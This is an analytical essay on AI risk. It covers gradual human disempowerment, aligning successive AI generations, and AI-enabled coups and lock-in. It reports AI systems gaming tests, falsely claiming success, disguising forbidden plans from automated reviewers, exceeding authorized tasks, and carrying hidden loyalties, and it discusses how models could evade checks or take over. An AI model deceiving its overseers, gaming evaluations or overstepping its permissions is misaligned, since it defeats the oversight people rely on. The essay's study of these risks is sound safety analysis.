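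Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that this makes people more dependent on the state, which has to enforce their property rights and collect the taxes. Another commenter, answering for him, pointed out that someone who loses their savings can still live on wages, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Kulveit also thinks consumers are a weak check on culture, because culture largely determines what consumers want.

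Davidson's argument about leaders is harder to answer. A few governments and companies control most advanced AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. If alignment works, each of them can have a truthful AI adviser far more capable than any human one. If these advisers warned them that they would lose control on their present course, they would have strong reasons to agree on limits. Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but both can do better by cooperating over time.

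A simple calculation shows what this comparison depends on. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 units a year while both limit how much control they give to AI. One that breaks the limit gains 5 a year until the other notices, k years later, and does the same. From then on each gains 1. If each rival values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, keeping the limit is worthwhile when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ [5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k]/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/2.

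If cheating takes a year to detect, δ has to be at least 0.5, and even quite impatient rivals would keep the agreement. If detection takes five years, δ has to be at least 0.87. If the cheater wins a lasting lead and keeps gaining 4 a year, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the agreement.

Davidson's argument therefore depends on cheating being easy to detect and its rewards being temporary. In his notes, while making the best case against his own view, he gives a reason to doubt that cheating would be easy to detect. One country's AI might have to inspect another country's training data and code to check that the other country's systems would honour an agreement, and that country might refuse for fear of losing secrets.

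The limit is also less likely to hold when there are more rivals. If each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five rivals and 36% with twenty. Davidson's argument against his own view assumes about twenty frontier companies, although he expects power to be more concentrated than that.

Even a leader who saw the danger clearly might accept it. Another co-author suggested in the comments that leaders might take a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which AI does as it pleases with whatever they ruled. If some leaders took it, their rivals would find it harder to refuse, because those rivals would need short-term power to survive into the long term. The co-author worried most that safe systems might perform much worse than unsafe ones, so that companies would know how to align AI and still not do it.

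Kulveit also questions whether the people at the top are in control. He expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the person who heads it, and cites Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the King's name though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly: Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown. On that reading, the example supports Jedlička's expectation of open conflict. But it also shows that a monarchy can keep its title for centuries after losing its power.

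Ordinary people would find the problem harder than leaders would. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that a corporation can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one strategy. Millions of personal assistants, each loyal to a user with different aims, would be harder to coordinate. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the original paper, also argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that humanity would remain at high risk of gradual disempowerment even if researchers solved alignment.

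The case that most people will lose power is therefore much stronger than the case that everyone will. Citizens could lose their bargaining power even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. The owners would lose power too only if they failed to agree, accepted the loss for short-term gain, or lost control of their institutions. Davidson worked through such a scenario and found it more convincing than he expected, though still unlikely.

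Some critics deny that giving up control would be bad. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post that announced Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy in the industrial revolution, an example that Kulveit and colleagues use as a warning. This objection is strongest if the people who lose power stay safe and prosperous and have a say in what replaces them.

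### How fast is gradual?

People keep some leverage as long as employers and governments need large numbers of them. The worst losses of leverage therefore seem to require AI that can replace nearly everyone, which is close to the definition of human-level AI. If so, severe disempowerment would begin around the same time as the supposed window and might not take long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people would lose control "quickly" once AI systems were competing with one another, and that no people would be left soon afterwards.

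In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest how the process could begin earlier. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those who use AI work more efficiently but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while most people still have jobs. This would be an early, partial form of disempowerment that people could still reverse.

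The mechanism itself has no fixed speed. Suppose people and AI-run businesses begin with equal shares of the economy, and the AI-run part grows faster by a continuous rate d. People's share after t years is then

1/(1 + e^(dt)), which falls to 5% when t = ln(19)/d.

This takes about 147 years if the difference is 2 percentage points a year, 29 years if it is 10 points, and about six years if it is 50 points. The competition is the same in all three cases, and none requires an AI to seize power.

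"Decades" is therefore one possible speed, and Kulveit and colleagues' main argument does not depend on it. But without it, gradual disempowerment would no longer be a clear alternative to the single-window view, because a six-year loss of influence starting at human-level AI would fit inside a window. It would be a different way to fail during crunch time, and one that aligning individual systems might not prevent.

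Speed also affects whether people can safely wait. Davidson argues that most of the work can be left until later, because a gradual danger will become easier to understand as it develops and people will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is plausible if the drift takes 50 years, but much less so if it takes six. The critics' two points are therefore hard to combine in full, because a slower process is easier to correct but looks less like part of a single window.

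Gradual disempowerment is a separate and serious danger only if it is slow enough to outlast the window and still hard to reverse. This is possible, because people could lose the ability to correct mistakes as slowly as they lose other forms of influence. But this claim is narrower than the general claim that AI will reduce human influence.

### Early signs in conversations and jobs

Sharma and colleagues have made the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. The team's affiliations are mostly with Anthropic and academic groups, and two members, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. On a test set, over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level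 scale.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

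| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | 0.01–0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 in the first category. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some personal conversations, users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, which a few later regretted.

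Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But this finding comes from conversations users chose to submit as feedback, and the kind of user who does so may have changed. The researchers do not claim to know the cause.

More tellingly, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Davidson's argument depends on people wanting truthful advisers and listening to them. If they prefer systems that flatter them or decide for them, companies have a reason to supply those instead. However, a rating given right after a conversation is weak evidence about what a president would want from an adviser on national survival.

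The study cannot show that society is losing control, partly because it counts people as empowered if they understand the world accurately and act on their own values, even if nothing they do has any effect. A citizen who knows that the government no longer needs her taxes or labour might therefore count as fully empowered. The definition also leaves out most loss of skill, though this is one reason people might be unable to take work back from AI. Finally, the study does not compare AI with advice from friends or websites, so it does not show whether AI makes people's judgement worse overall.

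Employment figures bear more directly on the economic part of the argument. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. AI is one possible cause. Remote work is another, because people can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners they would have to train remotely.

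Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would show only that one age group has fewer openings in some occupations. Young workers may find other jobs, and employers in these occupations still need experienced staff. Showing disempowerment would require evidence that workers across the workforce had lost income or bargaining power, and that companies and governments were treating people worse as a result.

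### What to watch for

80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are. It says the proposals by Kulveit and colleagues include new measures of how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics, but there is no agreed measure of this kind. The observations below would be evidence for or against particular steps of the argument.

| What to observe | Would strengthen the case | Would weaken the case |
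|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income and tax revenue | It falls for years while output grows | Displaced workers find new work and the share holds |
| Strikes and protests over AI | They fail because AI keeps operations running | They win rules that last |
| Organisations that try to overrule or remove their AI | They lose to competitors or no longer know how to do the work | They do so regularly and stay competitive |
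| Warnings from AI advisers | Leaders ignore them or choose systems that give none | Rivals act on them together |
| Governments funded mainly by AI companies | They neglect schools and other public services | They serve voters as well as before |

Some obvious indicators of disempowerment could mislead. Wages might rise until shortly before they collapse, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from Korinek and Suh. The share of decisions that AI makes is also weak evidence by itself, because a company may delegate nearly everything to AI and still be able to change course.

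A better test would be whether people can take a task back from AI. For example, a tax office could run without its AI for one week each year and record how much of the work its staff could still do. If that amount kept falling and nobody could afford to restore it, the office would have lost control of part of its work, even if its service had improved.

The absence of such signs is weak evidence that the danger is small, because AI cannot yet replace most workers. The most useful early evidence would come from places where AI already does much of the work, including AI companies.

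## Does aligning human-level AI solve the problem for the systems that follow?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems always did what their users intended. Another objection to the single-window view is that later systems might not do what their users intend, even if the first human-level ones do. A company that aligns its first human-level system will probably want to replace it with a better one within months, and somebody will then have to align the replacement. Successor alignment is the task of aligning each new generation of AI, increasingly with help from the previous one. Cotra's plan for crunch time relies on this working, and so does the premise that people would have little to worry about once they had a safe human-level AI.

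### Why the problem can return

The simplest reason is that developers keep changing how they train their models. Much of a language model's behaviour comes from later stages of training, in which developers reward some responses and discourage others. A successor goes through these stages again, often with new tasks and rewards, so it may not behave like its predecessor. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts experience with earlier models as evidence that new ones are safe, but also warns that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

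A new architecture could also make it harder to check whether a system is aligned. Some current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If a new design did most of its reasoning internally, researchers would have less to read.

As AI takes on harder work, people will also find it harder to judge the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, and the researchers think alignment research includes many of these. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the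 chance, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then decide what the results mean for a system they have not yet deployed.

If developers train an AI on human approval in such cases, it learns to produce work that looks right. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew that no solution existed. They could not check an AI's work this way on a problem that nobody had solved.

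A system that keeps learning after its release could also drift away from the behaviour its developers tested. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Gyges quotes in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks such a system would need constant adjustment as well as a good start. He is optimistic that engineers could manage this with control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and similar devices. Continued learning can also help, because the system trains on the situations it actually meets. But somebody has to check each update, because it is in effect a small new generation of the system.

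Finally, one generation may pass its errors to the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which an AI system called Agent N works with people to align Agent N+1 and estimates how likely it is that Agent N+1 has no hidden goals. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then does the same for Agent N+2. The plan requires the first agent to have no hidden goals. It also works best if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

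An agent with hidden goals could sabotage this work, but Bowkis and colleagues focus more on unintentional mistakes. An agent might invent a measure of honesty that has a flaw no reviewer notices. Later agents would optimise their successors for the flawed measure, and the developers would deploy a misaligned system, believing it was safe.

### The risk over several generations

Let p_i be the probability that generation i causes a catastrophe, given that no earlier generation has done so. Humanity gets through safely only if every generation does, so

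total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), with the product running over all the generations.

The total risk depends heavily on how p changes from one generation to the next. The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and every row assumes a 5% risk for the first generation.

| Change in p from one generation to the next | Total risk over ten generations | First generation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
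| None | 40% | 12% |
| Falls by a tenth | 28% | 18% |
| Falls by half | 9.7% | 52% |

If p, the chance of catastrophe from each generation of AI systems, halves with each generation, the first three account for nearly nine-tenths of the total risk, and those after the tenth add almost nothing. If p stays constant, a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain as long as new generations keep coming.

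In these terms, the single-window view claims that p falls quickly. If p is multiplied by the same factor r each generation, a window covering the first k generations contains roughly 1 − r^k of the total hazard. If r is 0.5, the first generation contains half the hazard and the first three contain 88%. If r is 0.9, the first generation contains a tenth, and it takes seven to reach half.

If p falls slowly, the view can still hold, but only if the generations arrive in quick succession. During an intelligence explosion, seven of them might appear within a year. Most of the risk would then fall in a short period, but people would have to solve the alignment problem seven times, with only weeks for each attempt. A funder who had correctly saved money for that year might still have prepared for the wrong task.

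Paul Christiano divided his own estimate in a similar way in April 2023. He gave a 15% probability that the AI systems people build would take over, and another 7% that those systems would not take over but would build smarter AI, leading to a later takeover. Nearly a third of his 22% total came from the successors. If the first systems did not take over, the remaining risk was about 8% (7/85). But he also thought that almost all of the 22% fell within ten years of AI that could make human labour obsolete, so both dangers would fit inside a window as long as Plan A's.

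These are one person's guesses at that date. Christiano said his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. He also considered a case where nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, though he doubted the question was fully coherent. He put the risk in that case at about 50% from the systems people build, and thought a takeover would eventually be perhaps 80–90% likely if the neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong. On those figures, surviving the first systems by luck would not make it safe to neglect the later ones.

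### Why p might fall quickly

Each generation of aligned AI adds to the workforce that aligns the next. These systems can work around the clock in large numbers, and they improve with each generation, while human researchers' abilities stay about the same. Gyges quotes a group of AI optimists who think that if each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, the process can continue indefinitely, "even to very high levels of capability".

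Millidge adds that alignment may get easier as models learn more. He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is simpler than bringing it about, and that models pick up human values from the large amount of text in which people discuss them. A more capable system might then understand its users' intentions better without any extra work. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

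Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can already do some of this work. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information, mostly in small open-weight models. The agents worked in teams of five. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the target model with it for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

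For all ten failures, the agents' leading method improved the model's score on a test that no agent had seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. People made proposals for seven of the failures, and the best AI method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid their human participants $150 an hour.

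One of their experiments comes closer to successor alignment. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but could not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

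A weaker model can therefore do useful work on aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of simulated audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only ten failures that people already knew how to describe. The experiment also tested only one round of alignment. To support the hope that p keeps falling, the newly aligned model would have to align its own successor at least as well, and so on up to systems that no person can check.

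### Why it might not

Alignment research lowers p only if its methods improve faster than the problem gets harder. Suppose p is proportional to the difficulty of the problem divided by the quality of the methods, and the methods become twice as good with each generation. Then p falls by a quarter each generation if the problem becomes 1.5 times as hard, and rises by a quarter if it becomes 2.5 times as hard. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the risk is rising. He thinks the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

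Chen and colleagues themselves see a reason alignment could fall behind capability research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour and the tests already existed. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one. Capability researchers usually get results sooner. And if nobody has noticed a type of failure, the agents have no test to optimise for.

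AI agents that do research also misbehave. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a reported result. But Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the tests themselves.

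Checks for misalignment in human-level AI would be less reliable for more capable systems. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a strategy for early human-level AI. Developers train a model, then examine it with many independent methods, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they retrain it. The essay expresses optimism that no model at about human level could get past half a dozen good checks at once. But it says the strategy will probably work less well once AI reasons much better than people, because alignment may become harder to achieve and the system may evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of.

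To see how much these two changes matter in a simple case, suppose that developers retrain from scratch until a model passes every check, and that aligned models always pass.

| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Misaligned models that pass the checks | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 6.9 | 31% |
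| 50% | 20% | 1.7 | 17% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.6 | 64% |

The first row roughly matches the 5% risk in the earlier example, assuming a misaligned model that passes causes a catastrophe. In the last row, the developers follow the same procedure and get the same reassuring result, but are wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. They can get some warning that alignment has become harder from the number of failed attempts. The warning is weaker when the models are also better at passing, since the developers then need fewer attempts.

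More research does not always give more assurance, because the findings may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that its successor has no hidden goals. To put numbers on their example, suppose the probability of hidden goals is initially 20%, and each paper's favourable finding is certain if the successor is safe but only half as likely if it has such goals. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.02%. But suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make their findings favourable whether or not the successor is safe. The probability would then be about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has examined.

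A flaw that later generations inherit adds to the total risk only once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first generation's safety research contains a flaw that every later generation copies and that eventually causes a catastrophe. If there is no other risk, the total risk is 5% however many generations follow. If each of ten generations instead had its own independent 5% risk, the total would be about 40%. People's best chance to prevent a catastrophe from an inherited flaw might be in the first generation, even if the catastrophe doesn't happen until the eighth.

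If flaws pass from one generation of AI to the next, the harm comes later, but the outcome may still be settled early. This supports the idea of a single window for action, unless later generations are good at finding their predecessors' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument for how errors could spread, but they do not show how often AI researchers would copy or correct a flaw.

Competition could keep p high even if one company did everything well. If five companies each build a version of a generation, p includes the risk from all five, and the most careful company can reduce the other four's share only if they adopt its methods or stop. Retraining also takes time, and *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that the strategy may require developers to have as long as they need, which rivals or regulators might not allow. OpenAI expressed a similar worry in a statement quoted in Engadget's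 *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### The models of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of alignment getting worse from one version to the next. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first.

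The fault may be connected to an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps trying will more often reach a point where it can only continue by doing something it has no permission to do. In this way, a new training method could bring back a problem that developers thought they had under control.

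Mint reports that in AISI's simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was also more likely than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised attack through the supply chain, the outside software that a target relies on. Some of this difference may reflect greater skill, because a model that can't complete an attack will look well behaved in such a test even if it is inclined to attack.

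GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that checks can work, because OpenAI found the problem and gave up a planned release. Engadget reports that the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Whether this training fixes the problem or hides it depends on how much of the bad behaviour the testers can see. A sufficiently capable model that is rewarded for appearing honest in the cases they check might learn to be honest only in those cases.

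Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk also worsened from one model to the next, but for a different reason, as the newer model's measured behaviour had improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, raised the rating to "low". Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the newer model has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios.

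Anthropic had already raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" before Opus 5.5, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The new rating is therefore no evidence that Opus 5.5 is less aligned than Opus 5. It does show that, even with good audit scores, events outside the audit could still change the company's estimate of the risk.

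The scores do not all improve together. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits people set for it. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Judging whether p is falling requires knowing which failures could cause a catastrophe, because an average across many kinds of behaviour could improve while the important one got worse.

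None of these models is better than humans at alignment research, and people could still recognise the failures once they found them. The cases show that developers can reduce known failures and that newer models do not automatically become safer. They provide much less evidence about a system whose mistakes no person could recognise. A long run of successes below human level would be weak evidence that the same methods work above it, because none would have tested what happens when human judgement fails.

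Researchers can imitate that situation to some extent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise AI on tasks that only specialists can judge, then asking specialists how much the non-experts missed. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, also using AI, looks for them. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the next generation's failures from what developers knew about the previous one. The model could be checked against past generations, whose failures are already known. If such predictions kept missing new kinds of failure, developers would have good reason to doubt that p was falling as fast as the single-window view requires.

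## Could power concentration or lock-in follow a technically safe transition?

If successor alignment works, each generation of AI does what its developers or users intend, no flaw passes to the next, and the chance that an AI seizes power for itself falls almost to zero. But people still give the orders, and they could use AI to seize power themselves. An obedient system that is good at helping a health minister plan a vaccination campaign will also be good at helping a defence minister plan the arrest of parliament.

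Power concentration and lock-in could both follow a technically safe transition, which is a problem for the third premise of the single-window argument, that safe AI will manage whatever dangers come later. Safe AI will do so only if the people in charge of it want it to, and they might bring about these dangers themselves. Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or the world. Lock-in means that a set of values or a regime becomes very hard to change for a very long time. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. For example, a junta that falls after ten years has concentrated power without locking anything in, and a treaty that nearly every country supports could lock in a rule without making anyone more powerful.

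### Why rulers need other people

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to keep payments going and technicians to run the networks, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power by doing these people's work. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, make the same point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They note that even a dictator's supporters can desert, but a completely loyal automated army never would.

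Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will gradually stop depending on people without anyone intending it, whereas a coup plotter would end that dependence on purpose.

The more people a plot to seize power needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. As a rough illustration, if a plot needs 200 people and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If AI does the work of all but ten, that chance rises to about 82%. The first figure is probably too low, because people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning.

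Copies of an AI model are even less independent. Ten thousand copies given the same order will nearly all obey or nearly all refuse. AI could therefore make coups easier or harder, depending on how its developers train it. A model that reliably refused to help overthrow a government might be a better obstacle than a conscript army, as long as the plotters couldn't retrain or replace it.

### Who the AI answers to

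Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Subordinates enforce much of the law that limits leaders by refusing to carry out illegal orders. An AI workforce that answered only to the person at the top would remove that check, even if the law stayed the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a system told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. Its developers must decide how confident the system has to be before it refuses an order that seems to conflict with the Constitution. Alignment research can make the system follow whichever rule they choose, but it doesn't settle which rule they should choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this choice deserves much more attention, and that AI could reduce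 the danger by refusing to help with extreme bids for power even when they are legal.

A hidden loyalty is harder to deal with, because the institution believes the system is loyal to it. An army might buy AI from a company whose chief executive had secretly arranged for it to favour him. By the definition used so far, this system is aligned with the executive and misaligned with the army. Tests for hidden goals might reveal the loyalty, but the people running them may work for the executive. If AI systems train their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on, like the inherited flaws that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Outside auditors would help only if the company gave them real access.

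Exclusive access matters because a group with much better AI than anyone else would also have much better strategic advice. At present, nobody keeps such an advantage for long. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But a four-month lead would matter more if progress sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological development into a decade or less. At ten times the old pace, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months used to. A company could also hold back its best systems during such rapid progress, as Cotra fears, and outsiders comparing released models would then underestimate its lead.

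Power could also concentrate without a coup. A company or country that is briefly ahead could buy up minerals and sites for power stations before others realise what they are worth, or use its influence to shape regulations in its own favour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends this argument to space. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that captured one-millionth of that output would have about 2,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could dominate every other country without attacking any of them or even making them poorer.

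Human and AI takeovers are also less separate than they were in the opening example. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* grants that an AI seizing a country for someone and then handing over the power would be some evidence that alignment was working. But the commenter expects that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the seizure and could not easily have other people control it at the same time. So a coup attempt adds to the risk of losing control to AI unless alignment is already close to perfect.

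### How a goal could outlast the people who chose it

A group that seized power would not necessarily keep it for a million years. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky relied on the possibility of extremely long-lasting regimes in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

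Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman made a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They claim that human-level AI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this, and some steps in their argument are more secure than others.

The first step is to record the goal. Writing preserves a rule but not its author's judgement, which is why people still argue about how an ancient scripture applies to modern medicine. An AI could spend years learning what the founders meant, including how they would handle thousands of difficult cases. Later officials could then consult it about new ones. If engineers learn to emulate human brains on computers, they could also store emulations of the founders.

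The record then has to survive. Any one copy of a digital file will eventually become damaged, but a computer can compare several copies and correct any bit that differs from the majority. The table assumes that each copy of a given bit has a 1% chance of damage between checks, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong at one check | Chance of at least one wrong majority in a million checks |
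|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Eleven copies cost less than four times as much as three and are hundreds of thousands of times as reliable. Real hardware fails far less often than this, and better codes need much less duplication. The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

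Next, the institution needs AI workers that share its goal. This is an alignment problem, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving an easier version of it would be enough. The workers would only need to be human-level, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. The alignment methods could be slow and expensive, because an institution that already dominated the world could ban any competing AI. The founders might also accept workers that shared their values only roughly, since the alternative is to leave control to later generations of people, who may share them even less.

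Those workers have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals. An institution could limit this drift by frequently resetting its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original judge, give each a different summary of the case and have them vote. Voting works for the same reason as the error correction and has the same weakness. If one persuasive argument would change every copy's mind, adding more copies doesn't help. The institution could respond by keeping its systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme case by halting philosophy altogether.

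Finally, it has to withstand attacks and disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that natural disasters pose about a 1 in 10,000 existential risk per century. If that rate held, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But the worst asteroid impacts and eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

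Human opponents would face an institution with far more loyal AI workers than there are people. In 2022, renting computing hardware that was probably at least as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Using it to watch one person continuously would have cost about $88,000 a year. On past trends, computing could become a hundred times cheaper in as little as a decade, or it could take much longer. That would bring the cost below $900 a year. The three authors doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

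They consider the arguments about storage and outside attack solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last a million years on Earth, because a regime could achieve that by letting nothing change. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, unless alien civilisations interfere.

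### Values, regimes and resources

*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if people could reasonably have expected many different outcomes before that time and only a few afterwards. The more obvious definition, that nobody is able to change the feature, would exclude a ruler who could change his mind at any moment but never will. MacAskill considers such rulers among the most important cases. He adopts the same definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of early events.

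Three different things could be locked in, and a regime is the simplest to imagine. MacAskill describes a dominant power that writes a constitution and aligns an AI with the goal of enforcing it. The AI either runs the country or is obeyed by every military and police system. The government stores copies of the AI in several places, and whenever it suspects that the working versions have drifted, it starts up the original and consults it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

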